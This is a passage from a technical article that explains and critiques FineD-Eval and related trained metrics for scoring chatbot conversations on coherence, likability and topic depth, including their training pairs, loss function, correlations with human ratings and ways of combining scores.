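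The other likability strategy counts utterances with a positive emotion, on the theory that people express more positive emotion when they enjoy a conversation. According to Hugging Face's *T5-base fine-tuned for Emotion Recognition*, the model used for this labels each text as sadness, joy, love, anger, fear or surprise. Joy and love are presumably the positive ones. There is no neutral option, so the model must assign an emotion even to a remark such as "I need to go to the dentist." It was right for 93% of 2,000 test texts, but the sample texts on the page are about feelings ("i have a feeling i kinda lost my best friend"), and many chat messages are not.

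The dentist remark comes from an example in the worse group. An employee asks for a day off, the boss asks why, the employee mentions the dentist, and the boss promises to get Bob to cover. Zhang and colleagues reasonably find the conversation uninteresting, but a boss who grants the request at once doesn't seem dislikable. On the FED dataset, the number of positive utterances had a correlation of only 0.11 with the likability ratings, which could easily be due to chance.

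### Topic depth as a lack of entailment

Zhang and colleagues reason that people who discuss a topic in depth keep adding information, so their utterances differ in meaning. People who are not interested give dull replies such as "Ok" or "Good to know." The researchers apply the same natural language inference model to all *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs among a conversation's *k* utterances, not only neighbouring ones. They then average the entailment scores and treat a low average as a sign of depth.

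The table shows this calculation for three invented conversations. Each has four utterances, and so 4 × 3/2 = 6 pairs. All three open with "I spent a week in Lisbon." In the first, the next lines are "Lisbon is nice", "Yes, it's nice there" and "It really is nice." In the second, the speakers discuss the old trams, a crowded ride up to the castle and whether walking would have been better. In the third, they jump to a brother who sells insurance, then to jazz, then to Tuesday's snow. The scores are also invented, but plausible.

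| Pair of utterances | Repetitive | Developing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Average | 0.413 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The repetitive conversation scores above 0.10 and correctly goes into the worse group. The developing conversation scores below 0.01 and goes into the better group, but so does the random one, which scores even lower. Unrelated sentences do not entail each other, so a conversation that changes the subject with every line is rated as deep. Shuffling the lines would not change the result much, because the average covers all pairs in any order.

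Zhang and colleagues argue that differences in meaning reflect depth because most conversations between people stay on topic. That seems reasonable for DailyDialog, but they note that topic shifts are common in ConvAI2 because the speakers keep introducing new facts about themselves. Some of the "deep" examples from ConvAI2 may therefore be exchanges in which two people take turns listing hobbies.

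The worse group has a problem too. One of its examples, with an average of 0.599, consists of five lines in which two people say goodbye: "I'll call you later", "See you later" and so on. The lines do repeat one another, but almost every conversation ends this way, including deep ones. These five lines could be the end of a longer conversation, because Zhang and colleagues cut conversations of more than ten utterances into pieces for training. In that case, the label gives no information about what came before.

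Length also matters, because the same repeated remark can make a short conversation count as shallow but not a long one. Four utterances have six pairs, so a single pair with a score above 0.60 pushes the average over 0.10. Ten utterances have 45 pairs, so the scores must add up to more than 4.5, which takes at least five near-certain entailments.

### What each strategy contributes

Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate sub-metric on the pairs from each strategy and tested each one on the FED dataset. The table shows each sub-metric's Spearman correlations with four of the human ratings and its average correlation across eight (the three target dimensions, understanding, flexibility, informativeness, diversity and overall impression).

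| Strategy | Coherence | Likability | Topic depth | Overall impression | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Question-answer relevance | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Contradiction | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Positive utterances | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Entailment | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, all the strategies work as expected. This is clearest for entailment, which correlates far better with topic depth (and with diversity, at 0.53) than with anything else. Contradiction scoring has the highest average correlation, but it correlates about equally well with coherence, likability and topic depth, so it is hard to call it a likability strategy. It also predicts coherence better than shuffling does. One explanation is that the human ratings overlap so much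 that any sign of a good conversation correlates with all of them.

Shuffling relies on the safest assumption, that a shuffled conversation is less coherent than the original, but it has the lowest average of the five sub-metrics. Contradiction scoring does best, even though some of its bad examples, such as a polite refusal in a shop, are poor examples of dislikability. A sub-metric can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are scattered and the other examples are useful to learn from, but it learns little from perfectly labelled examples that are too easy.

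The entailment sub-metric's correlation with coherence is 0.23, which is mild evidence that the sub-metric doesn't mainly reward random topic changes. If it did, the correlation should be around zero or negative. But the FED dataset mixes chatbots and humans, which raises such correlations in general, so a test on conversations that jump between subjects would be more informative.

Combining two strategies for the same dimension improves results on that dimension. The coherence sub-metric, trained on both shuffling and question-answer relevance, reaches 0.53 on coherence, and the likability sub-metric reaches 0.52 on likability. However, contradiction scoring alone does better than the combined likability sub-metric on topic depth (0.49 against 0.41) and slightly better on the average of all eight ratings (0.45 against 0.44).

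### Damaging conversations in subtler ways

Other metrics use bad examples made entirely by damaging good conversations, mostly in subtler ways than shuffling every utterance. In DynaEval, utterance replacement swaps one random utterance for an irrelevant one from another conversation, and speaker-level shuffling reorders one person's utterances while keeping the other's in order.

Both kinds of damage are fairly easy to detect. On the three collections that *DynaEval* covers, the trained metric picked the original over the damaged version 85% to 94% of the time for replacement and 90% to 99% for speaker-level shuffling. On ConvAI2, averaging the similarity of neighbouring utterances was enough to recognize 93% of the speaker-shuffled conversations. *DynaEval* concludes that replacement is the harder task and therefore better for training, but the gap is large only on ConvAI2. On a collection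 of empathetic conversations, the metric detected replacement more easily than shuffling.

A model that can tell original conversations from altered ones may still disagree with human ratings. S-DiCoh, an older coherence model, picked the original conversation over a version with replaced utterances 67% to 84% of the time. But on the FED dataset, its scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with human ratings of coherence and −0.07 with ratings of overall impression.

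A training pair shows only which conversation is better. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2022), in *SelF-Eval*, added degrees of damage. They take a conversation of *n* rounds, replace *i* of its turns with random ones from other conversations, and assign it the score

(*n* − *i*)/*n*.

A four-round conversation thus gets 1 with no replacements, 0.75 with one, 0.5 with two, 0.25 with three and 0 with four. These graded scores seem to help. When Ma and colleagues trained their metric only to tell original conversations from damaged ones, its correlation with the FED coherence ratings fell from 0.44 to 0.34.

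The scores are still rough guesses. As Ma and colleagues point out, the formula gives every round equal weight, although replacing a greeting probably does less harm than replacing a later turn. It also assumes that each replacement lowers quality by the same amount, but three replacements may ruin a six-round conversation as much as four. A replacement can also fit by chance. "That sounds great!" is an acceptable reply to many remarks, so some "damaged" conversations in SelF-Eval and DynaEval are probably fine.

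Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *DEAM*, argue that all these changes to the text are too blunt, because advanced chatbots rarely produce replies that are completely off topic. They edit the meaning of the conversation instead, using Abstract Meaning Representation, which turns a sentence into a graph with concepts as nodes and the relations between them as links. One model converts the conversation into graphs, a program edits the graphs, and a second model turns them back into sentences. There are four kinds of edit:

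- Contradiction copies part of a graph to another place in negated form or with an antonym. A speaker who liked Oscar the Grouch from *Sesame Street* later hates him.
- Coreference inconsistency replaces a pronoun with another pronoun or a noun from the same conversation, so that "he" becomes "they".
- Irrelevancy swaps a concept for one from another utterance, so that someone asks about listening to *Sesame Street* instead of watching it.
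- Decreased engagement deletes a question, the most detailed utterance, or details within utterances.

To compare the methods, Ghazarian and colleagues trained the same classifier on the same good conversations and changed only the bad ones. The classifier's correlation with the FED coherence ratings was 0.32 with DynaEval's bad examples and 0.47 with DEAM's. On DSTC9-Interactive the gap was smaller, at 0.14 for DynaEval and 0.19 for DEAM. Classifiers trained on the cruder examples did little better than chance at recognizing DEAM's, while the classifier trained on DEAM's examples recognized the cruder ones well. Leaving out any of DEAM's four edits lowered the correlation on the FED dataset. Leaving out decreased engagement lowered it most, to 0.34, although that edit removes detail, which has more to do with topic depth than with coherence.

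Part of DEAM's advantage could come from an unintended clue, because only the bad conversations are converted to graphs and back to text. The graphs drop tense and the passive voice, so "He was really hated in 2012" comes back as "He really hated in 2012". The conversion also tidies up the typing. In one sample, "My friends dogs know like 50 commands" becomes "My friend's dog knows like 50 commands". A classifier could therefore learn that sloppy typing indicates a good conversation, which might even help on the FED dataset, where human partners got the highest ratings. Converting the good conversations to graphs and back without editing them would remove the clue.

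### Faults that the bad examples miss

Ghazarian and colleagues checked their edits against 50 poor conversations, half from the FED dataset and half from DSTC9-Interactive. The edits covered most of the frequent faults, but not replies that make no sense. They note that imitating such replies mostly requires an external source of knowledge about the world.

This gap matters more now that chatbots have improved. For *Soda-Eval*, researchers read 100 conversations written by GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and compared the faults they found with those Finch and colleagues had counted in older chatbots.

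| Fault | Older chatbots | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant reply | 48% | 0% |
| Lack of common sense | 28% | 12% |
| Incoherence, such as a contradiction | 15% | 14% |
| Repetition | 7% | 8% |
| None | 47% | 71% |

Irrelevant replies, which utterance replacement imitates, had almost disappeared. Contradictions remained, and in about half of them speakers contradicted their own earlier statements, so DEAM's contradiction edit is still useful. But no method described here produces failures of common sense, such as a speaker mentioning a surprise party to the guest of honour.

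FineD-Eval's entailment strategy only partly captures the way chatbots repeat themselves. It puts repetitive conversations in the worse group, but these are repetitive in the way that people are, as when both speakers say goodbye three times. A chatbot may instead open every reply with "That's great" and then ask another question. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data* (2023), chatbots built on GPT-3 repeated themselves in 3.8% of their turns and sometimes got stuck in a loop.

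Recent lists of chatbot faults include some that these methods leave out. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) lists replies that overlook important information from the user. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) adds replies in the wrong form and replies with unsupported or invented content. A made-up fact can be fluent, relevant and consistent with everything before it, so shuffling, replacement and relevance scoring would not produce an example of it.

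A newer approach is to have a large language model write the bad replies. *Soda-Eval* describes a coherence evaluator trained on good and deliberately misleading replies, both written by a commercial model. In principle, this method can imitate any fault that a prompt can describe, including a lack of common sense. However, the faults a model writes on request may not resemble the ones it makes by accident.

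## Training a scorer for each dimension

FineD-Eval has one sub-metric each for coherence, likability and topic depth. All three have the same design, so the differences between them come from their training pairs.

### From a conversation to a number

To score the conversation about Lisbon, a sub-metric first joins the utterances into one text, separated by a special marker. The text goes into RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model that splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and produces 768 numbers for each token. RoBERTa processes the whole conversation at once, so the numbers for a word depend on the words around it. For example, the numbers for "lonely" in the chatbot's last reply would be different if the person hadn't just used the same word.

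Average pooling takes the mean of all these lists, number by number. The result is one list of 768 numbers, however long the conversation is. A linear layer multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get a single number, *z*. The sigmoid function turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

For example, a *z* of 0 becomes 0.5, a *z* of 0.2 becomes 0.55 and a *z* of 0.49 becomes 0.62.

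RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words, so longer conversations lose some of their text. Conversations in the FED dataset average about 114 words and fit within the limit, but those with newer chatbots often don't. In the test set of a 2025 challenge, the chatbots wrote 193 words per turn on average, so the limit would cover fewer than two exchanges. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to that challenge with scorers built on ModernBERT, a newer encoder that accepts about 8,000 tokens.

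### Learning from pairs

In training, the sub-metric scores both conversations of a pair, and a margin ranking loss turns the two scores into a penalty. If *x*₁ is the score of the first conversation and *x*₂ that of the second, the loss is

max(0, −*y* × (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.1),

where *y* is 1 if the first conversation is the better one and −1 if the second is. Suppose the better conversation comes first and scores 0.62, while the worse one scores 0.55. The loss is −0.07 + 0.1 = 0.03, and training adjusts the weights in RoBERTa and the linear layer to widen the gap. Once the gap reaches 0.1, the loss is 0 and the pair has no further effect. If the worse conversation had the 0.62 and the better one the 0.55, the loss would be 0.17.

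The formula in the FineD-Eval paper lacks the minus sign. Without it, the correctly ordered pair above would have a loss of 0.17, and the loss would reach 0 only when the worse conversation scored at least 0.1 higher than the better one, which would train the sub-metric backwards. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, since the published sub-metrics correlate positively with human ratings. PyTorch's *MarginRankingLoss* has the minus sign, as does the version that Zhang and colleagues used for DynaEval, with a margin of 1 instead of 0.1.

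Zhang and colleagues present each pair in both orders so that the sub-metric can't learn to favour a position. This makes almost no difference here because the network scores each conversation separately, without any information about its position. Swapping the two conversations in the example changes the sign of both *y* and the difference, so the loss is still 0.03.

Order matters more for metrics that read two texts together. *PEAR* (2026) describes a machine translation metric that compares two translations of a sentence and predicts how much better one is. The metric is also trained on both orders, with an extra penalty when the two predicted differences do not cancel out.

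Instead of comparing pairs, one can train a classifier to label single conversations as good or bad, as Ghazarian and colleagues did for DEAM. Zhang and colleagues prefer pairs because the model can learn from many comparisons what distinguishes good conversations from bad ones. A classifier could learn this too, and the evidence for pairs is mixed. *Towards Quantifiable Dialogue Coherence Evaluation* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests several losses for a metric that scores the coherence of single replies. On one set of replies, a ranking loss and a classification loss gave nearly the same Spearman correlation with human ratings (0.504 and 0.505). On another set, the ranking loss did somewhat better (0.389 against 0.353).

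The margin loss does have an advantage in how it spreads the scores. A classification loss keeps pushing good examples towards 1 and bad ones towards 0, while the margin loss stops once the gap between them reaches 0.1. Ye and colleagues criticise metrics trained only on good and bad examples for giving extreme scores where people would use the middle of the scale. Raters gave the conversation about kebabs 0.8 for coherence, while DEAM scored it 0.99 and FineD-Eval's coherence sub-metric scored it 0.61.

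### The training runs

Besides the 100,000 training pairs per collection, Zhang and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs for validation. They trained in batches of 32 for up to ten passes through the data, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.00001. Every 2,000 steps they measured the share of validation pairs in which the sub-metric scored the better conversation higher. They stopped early if ten checks in a row showed no improvement, and kept the version with the best result. One pass took about 45 minutes on a single graphics processor, so a full run took at most about seven and a half hours.

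The published correlations are averages over ten versions of each sub-metric, trained with five random seeds on each of DailyDialog and ConvAI2. The seeds vary the chance elements of training, so someone who trains a single version may get better or worse results than these averages.

This process uses no human ratings. The validation pairs come from the same strategies as the training pairs, so the researchers kept the version that best recognised constructed examples. As the results for S-DiCoh showed, that version does not necessarily agree best with people.

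Zhang and colleagues also split training conversations of more than ten utterances into pieces of fewer than ten. The program pads every conversation in a batch to the length of the longest, so a single long one would waste a lot of memory. They did not split conversations when scoring them. FED conversations average about 13 utterances and DSTC9-Interactive conversations about 28, so the sub-metrics often score conversations longer than any they trained on. Their training data contained no examples of faults that develop over more than ten utterances, such as a contradiction of something said twenty lines earlier.

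Researchers still use this kind of training. *MUSIC* (2025) describes how to create conversation pairs, again without human labels, for reward models, which score a language model's output during its training. In most existing reward-model data, the two conversations in a pair differ mainly in the last turn. In *MUSIC*, they differ across several turns.

### What a score of 0.6 means

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it is 0.03 for 0.62 and 0.55 and also for 0.32 and 0.25. Training therefore doesn't make 0.6 mean "fairly coherent" or "better than 60% of conversations". Cheng (2026) notes in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores preserves the ranking, so the values themselves have no meaning for a ranking. For example, squaring every score would turn 0.6 into 0.36 without changing the Spearman correlation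 with human ratings.

For the same reason, scores from different sub-metrics are not on the same scale. FineD-Eval gave the kebab conversation 0.61 for coherence, 0.19 for likability and 0.06 for topic depth, while raters gave it 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of how researchers can use the scores to find what to improve, and both sets of scores do rank the three dimensions in the same order. But 0.06 might be a typical score from the topic depth sub-metric. A user could check this by scoring a few hundred other conversations and seeing where 0.06 falls among them.

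An undefined scale can cause trouble when scores for different prompts are compared. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models on prompts with four replies each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One model learned only how the ratings of replies to the same prompt differed, while another also learned each prompt's average rating. The differences-only model ranked replies to the same prompt slightly better, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly against 75.3%. But when the researchers pooled the replies to all prompts and kept the 30% that each model scored highest, the differences-only model's selection had an average rating 0.12 points lower, because it had not learned to compare replies to different prompts.

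A coherence scorer trained only on conversations and their shuffled versions would have the same weakness. It would learn which order of the lines is better, but not which of two intact conversations is more coherent. FineD-Eval's other four strategies avoid this because they compare different conversations.

A model avoids the scale problem if it learns to predict the ratings themselves. Elizabeth and colleagues trained one such model per dimension, minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. A prediction of 4 then corresponds to a 4 from the raters, but this approach needs human-rated conversations, and other raters may use the scale differently. In the 2025 challenge, relevance ratings ran from 0 to 100 in the training data and from 1 to 10 in the test data. Ye and colleagues combined the two approaches by first training their metric to rank replies and then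 adjusting it with 270 human ratings, far fewer than training from scratch would need.

### Does each sub-metric measure its own dimension?

Zhang and colleagues tested every sub-metric against the human ratings of all three dimensions in the FED dataset. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Sub-metric | Human coherence | Human likability | Human topic depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | **0.529** | 0.477 | 0.405 |
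| Likability | 0.429 | **0.522** | 0.414 |
| Topic depth | 0.233 | 0.369 | **0.565** |

Educational testing has a standard way to read such a table, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to metrics for generated text. A score should agree well with other measures of the same quality (convergent validity) and clearly less well with measures of different qualities (divergent validity). The highest number in every row and column should therefore be on the diagonal, and it is.

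The evidence is strongest for topic depth. The topic depth sub-metric predicts its own dimension better than the other sub-metrics do, by at least 0.15, and its correlation with coherence is only 0.23. The likability sub-metric predicts likability only 0.045 better than the coherence sub-metric does, a gap that chance could easily explain with 125 conversations.

The off-diagonal values should not be zero, because the qualities are correlated, as essay traits are in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026).

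If the coherence sub-metric predicted likability only because coherent conversations tend to be likable, its correlation with likability would be about 0.53 times the correlation between the human ratings of the two qualities. No two qualities in the FED dataset correlate above 0.88, so the sub-metric's correlation with likability would be at most about 0.53 × 0.88 = 0.47. The actual correlation is slightly higher, at 0.48, so the sub-metric may also respond to other things that people like in a conversation.

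A score meant for one dimension can correlate more strongly with human ratings of another. Xiao and colleagues found this in G-Eval, which prompts a language model to score summaries. The coherence score from its GPT-4 version correlated at 0.75 with experts' ratings of fluency and also with their ratings of relevance, but at only 0.65 with their ratings of coherence.

FineD-Eval's sub-metrics do not always predict their own dimension best. On DSTC9-Interactive, the coherence sub-metric correlates best with human ratings on every dimension. Even for topic depth, its correlation is 0.18, compared with 0.13 for the topic depth sub-metric. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the raters paid most attention to features related to coherence. A low topic depth score on such conversations is therefore weak evidence that they are shallow.

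### What training adds to the proxy scores

Since proxy scores sorted most of the training conversations, they could also serve as metrics without any training. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the FED dataset. The fairest comparison is between each proxy score and a sub-metric trained only on the pairs from that strategy. The table shows how well each correlates with human ratings of the strategy's target dimension, and how much training adds to the correlation on that dimension and on the other two. The gains are calculated from unrounded figures.

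| Strategy | Dimension | Proxy score | Trained sub-metric | Gain | Average gain on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer relevance | Coherence | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Contradiction | Likability | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Positive utterances | Likability | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Entailment | Topic depth | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training helps in every case. Zhang and colleagues explain that the proxy scores miss features of the whole conversation that the sub-metrics pick up. The relevance model, for instance, checks one question and its answer at a time, so it can't score a conversation without questions, while RoBERTa takes the whole conversation as input. Each mistake, such as a remark that the emotion classifier mislabels, also directly affects the proxy score of its conversation, but training evens out scattered mistakes.

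However, much of the gain is not specific to the intended dimension. Training on question-answer relevance raises the correlation with likability by 0.20, slightly more than it does for coherence. Training on entailment raises the correlation with likability by 0.23, slightly more than it does for topic depth. The sub-metrics seem to learn a good deal about overall conversation quality as well as the dimension they are named for.

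The positive-utterance strategy is the clearest example. The number of positive utterances barely correlates with likability in the FED dataset, but the scores of a sub-metric trained on conversations sorted by that number correlate with likability at 0.41. The two groups of training conversations probably differ in other ways too. Conversations in which every line is positive may be mostly friendly chats, while those with fewer than two positive lines may include more errands and complaints. A high likability score could mean that a conversation resembles a friendly chat, even if the chatbot never expresses joy or love.

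## Combining the separate scores into one

A researcher comparing two versions of a chatbot often wants a single score for each conversation. FineD-Eval offers two ways to get one, and both end by taking a plain average of the coherence, likability and topic depth scores. Zhang and colleagues expected this average to predict every human rating better than the separate scores do, because people's ratings of different qualities are correlated.

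### Averaging three models or training one

The simpler variant, the metric ensemble, runs the three separately trained sub-metrics on a conversation and averages their outputs.

The other variant uses multitask learning, which means training one model on several tasks at once. It has a single copy of RoBERTa-base, the shared encoder, with three linear layers on top, one per dimension. Every training batch mixes pairs for all three dimensions in roughly equal numbers, and the model minimises the sum of the three losses:

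total loss = coherence loss + likability loss + topic depth loss.

Suppose the coherence pairs in a batch have a loss of 0.03, the likability pairs 0 and the topic depth pairs 0.17, for a total of 0.20. Training updates the coherence and topic depth layers using their own losses, leaves the likability layer unchanged, and updates the encoder using the total. The encoder therefore has to learn features of a conversation that help score all three dimensions.

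Multitask learning lets the user store and run one large model instead of three, but it does not save training time. One pass through the data takes about 2.5 hours, compared with 2.25 hours for three separate sub-metrics at 45 minutes each.

The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings on the FED dataset. The second column gives the sub-metric trained for each dimension. No sub-metric was trained for overall impression, so the last row uses coherence, the best single sub-metric.

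| Human rating | Single sub-metric | Average of three sub-metrics | Multitask model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.529 | 0.583 | 0.577 |
| Likability | 0.522 | 0.648 | 0.649 |
| Topic depth | 0.565 | 0.612 | 0.662 |
| Overall impression | 0.530 | 0.655 | 0.662 |

Combining the scores clearly helps on this dataset. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, raising the correlation from 0.53 to 0.655 means ranking about 73% of conversation pairs correctly instead of 68%. The multitask model and the ensemble differ much less. The multitask model is better at topic depth and slightly worse at coherence, and its average correlation is a little lower than the ensemble's on the two other benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. The choice between them depends mostly on how much computation each needs.

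### What the separate scores add

In the kebab conversation, the chatbot's replies fit the questions but add little. It replies "That's just the way it is" when the person asks what is special about kebabs, and "More than a few" when the person asks how many friends are too many.

| | Coherence | Likability | Topic depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| FineD-Eval (ensemble) | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.287 |
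| DEAM | 0.99 | | | |
| DynaEval | | | | 0.23 |

FineD-Eval's overall score is the mean, (0.61 + 0.19 + 0.06) / 3 = 0.287. DEAM gives the conversation a nearly perfect score, which is reasonable for coherence but doesn't reflect the chatbot's dull answers. DynaEval's score of 0.23 suggests that the conversation is poor but doesn't show why.

The combined score of 0.287 has the same problem as DynaEval's score. A conversation with 0.06 for coherence, 0.19 for likability and 0.61 for topic depth would also get 0.287, but its developer would need to improve the chatbot's coherence rather than its topic depth. The developer can tell the two cases apart from the separate scores if they also check what a typical score is for each sub-metric.

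Zhang and colleagues give two more examples, this time with ranks among the 125 conversations. In the conversation the raters ranked best, a chatbot helps someone whose croissants are not flaky enough. The ensemble ranks it 3rd and the multitask model 5th, while DynaEval ranks it 14th and DEAM 21st. In a conversation the raters ranked 119th, the chatbot calls the user a Luddite. The ensemble ranks it 113th and the multitask model 120th, while DynaEval ranks it 70th and DEAM 78th.

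The researchers picked these three conversations themselves, so they are weak evidence of accuracy, but they do show when separate scores are useful. The croissant conversation got full marks on all three dimensions and the Luddite one got low marks on all three, so a single number describes them well enough. A single number loses the most information for the kebab conversation, which is good in one respect and bad in the others.

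### Why averaging helps

If the sub-metrics make different mistakes, some of those mistakes cancel out in the average. A formula from the theory of psychological tests shows by how much. Hall uses it in *Correlation-based Feature Selection for Discrete and Numeric Class Machine Learning* to choose inputs for prediction programs, and credits it to a 1964 work by Ghiselli. In Hall's example, a set of tests covering learning ability, reading and manual dexterity predicts success in a mechanics course better than any one of the tests.

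Take *k* scores, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Let r̄ be their average correlation with the human rating and ρ̄ their average correlation with one another. The correlation of their sum with the human rating is

r = *k* r̄ / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1) ρ̄).

The numerator is the sum of the scores' correlations with the rating. The expression under the root is the variance of the summed scores, which consists of *k* variances of 1 and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances that average ρ̄. Averaging the scores instead of summing them gives the same correlation.

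On the FED dataset, the three sub-metrics correlate with overall impression at 0.53, 0.49 and 0.36, which add up to 1.38. The ensemble reaches 0.655, so

0.655 = 1.38 / √(3 + 6ρ̄),

which gives ρ̄ ≈ 0.24. The sub-metrics agree with one another far less than the human ratings do, whose correlations run from 0.38 to 0.88. If the sub-metrics agreed perfectly, the average would do no better than a typical one of them, at 0.46. If they had nothing in common, it would reach 0.80. Above a ρ̄ of about 0.63, the average would be worse than the coherence sub-metric alone.

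Zhang and colleagues also tested the sub-metrics in pairs. The results imply a correlation of 0.38 between the coherence and likability scores, 0.19 between likability and topic depth, and 0.13 between coherence and topic depth. The mean of the three is again 0.24.

A value this low suggests that the sub-metrics make mostly unrelated errors. If they were correlated only because each reflects overall quality, the correlation between any two would be the product of their correlations with overall impression. For coherence and likability that is 0.53 × 0.49 = 0.26, and the average over the three pairs is 0.21, close to the 0.24 that the results imply. Only coherence and likability are noticeably more correlated than this calculation predicts.

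The formula assumes that all the scores have the same spread and that the correlations are linear (Pearson). Neither is quite true here, because Zhang and colleagues average the sub-metrics' raw scores and report rank correlations, which are themselves averages over ten trained versions. If the assumptions held exactly, every human rating would imply the same ρ̄. Likability also gives 0.24, but coherence gives 0.19 and topic depth 0.35, so 0.24 is an estimate.

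### One number that predicts every dimension best

The ensemble's single score predicts human ratings of coherence, likability and topic depth better than the sub-metric for each quality does. Even the average of the coherence and topic depth scores correlates more strongly with human likability ratings (0.55) than the sub-metric trained for likability does (0.52).

The average of the separate scores predicts human coherence ratings more accurately than the coherence score does, which is a problem for a metric promoted for separating the dimensions. But the average gives the same prediction for coherence, likability and topic depth, so it can't show that a chatbot is strong on one and weak on another.

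The combined score beats the individual sub-metrics partly because the human ratings overlap a great deal, so any sign that a conversation is good helps to predict all of them. The overlap may come from a halo effect or from the mix of good and bad conversation partners in the FED dataset. The sub-metrics are also still weak, and each is noisy enough to benefit from being averaged with the others. If the coherence sub-metric correlated with human coherence at 0.9 and everything else stayed the same, the average of the three would reach only about 0.74, and the coherence sub-metric alone would be much better.

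A fairer test of the fine-grained claim is whether the differences between the scores follow the differences between the human ratings. When the topic depth score is low compared with the coherence score, do people also rate depth lower than coherence? The published correlations allow a rough answer. For two standardised scores, the correlation between the two differences is

(sum of the two matching correlations − sum of the two crossed ones) / (√(2 − 2ρₛ) × √(2 − 2ρₕ)),

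where ρₛ is the correlation between the two scores and ρₕ the one between the two human ratings. For topic depth and coherence, the top line is 0.565 + 0.529 − 0.233 − 0.405 = 0.456. With ρₛ at 0.13 and ρₕ at 0.6, an assumed value near the middle of the published range, the result is about 0.39. The same calculation gives 0.27 for topic depth and likability, and 0.15 for coherence and likability.

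FineD-Eval's scores therefore contain some information about separate dimensions, mostly depth. A gap between the topic depth and coherence scores, as in the kebab conversation, probably reflects a real difference, but a gap between coherence and likability is weak evidence of one, since chance alone could produce a correlation of 0.15 with 125 conversations.

### What a plain average really weighs

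In a plain average of the three scores, the one that varies most between conversations has the most influence on the ranking, even though all three have equal weight. The invented scores below show an extreme case.

| Conversation | Coherence | Likability | Topic depth | Plain mean | Mean of standardised scores | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.42 | −0.43 | 3.0 |
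| B | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.16 | 2.7 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 2.0 |

D ranks first and A last on both likability and topic depth. The plain mean ranks A first and D last, as coherence does, because the coherence scores are about seven times as spread out as the likability scores. Standardising each score, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, makes all three vary equally and puts D first. Averaging the ranks (1 is best) gives the same order.

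*Ratings and rankings* (2011) discusses composite indicators, which combine several measurements into a single figure. It points out that people choose the weights as if they expressed importance, but each measurement's actual influence depends on its variance. In most of the cases the paper examined, no set of weights would have given the measurements their intended importance.

When two real metrics are averaged, the result can closely follow just one of them. Yeh and colleagues averaged pairs of metrics that score single replies, including USL-H and DEB, which estimates whether a reply fits the conversation. On six sets of replies, USL-H's Pearson correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.50, but the average's correlation was always within about 0.03 of DEB's. On one set, the correlation was 0.32 for USL-H, 0.18 for DEB and 0.20 for their average. Adding USL-H made little difference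 even where it was the better metric, most likely because DEB's scores vary much more.

FineD-Eval probably has a milder form of this problem. The effective weights of its three sub-metrics can be estimated by finding the weights that best reproduce the ensemble's correlations with human ratings of coherence, likability and topic depth from those of the sub-metrics. Coherence and likability get about equal weight, and topic depth gets a little over half as much as either. These weights predict a correlation of 0.656 with overall impression, and the actual figure is 0.655, so the estimate seems sound. Topic depth therefore affects the combined score less than its one-third share suggests, which may be why the ensemble trails the multitask model on topic depth.

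Standardising needs a collection of conversations to compute the averages and standard deviations from, so a conversation's score depends on the collection used. It also magnifies the differences in a score that barely varies, even if those differences are only noise. Ranks depend on the collection too, and they discard the size of the gaps between scores. Unequal spread causes the same problem when researchers average a language model's ratings on several dimensions.

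### Choosing the weights

A common way to combine the scores is to take their unweighted average. *D-Score* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses four scorers with a shared encoder to rate a reply's fluency, coherence with the context, logical consistency and appropriateness, then averages the four ratings with equal weight. FineD-Eval's multitask variant applies much the same design to whole conversations.

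The alternative is to take the weights from human ratings. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *MME-CRS*, did this for a contest on scoring single replies, which they won. They measured each sub-metric's correlation *S* with the human ratings on samples of 300 dialogues, set negative values to 0, and computed the weights as

*wₖ* = *Sₖ*^*d* / (*S*₁^*d* + *S*₂^*d* + …).

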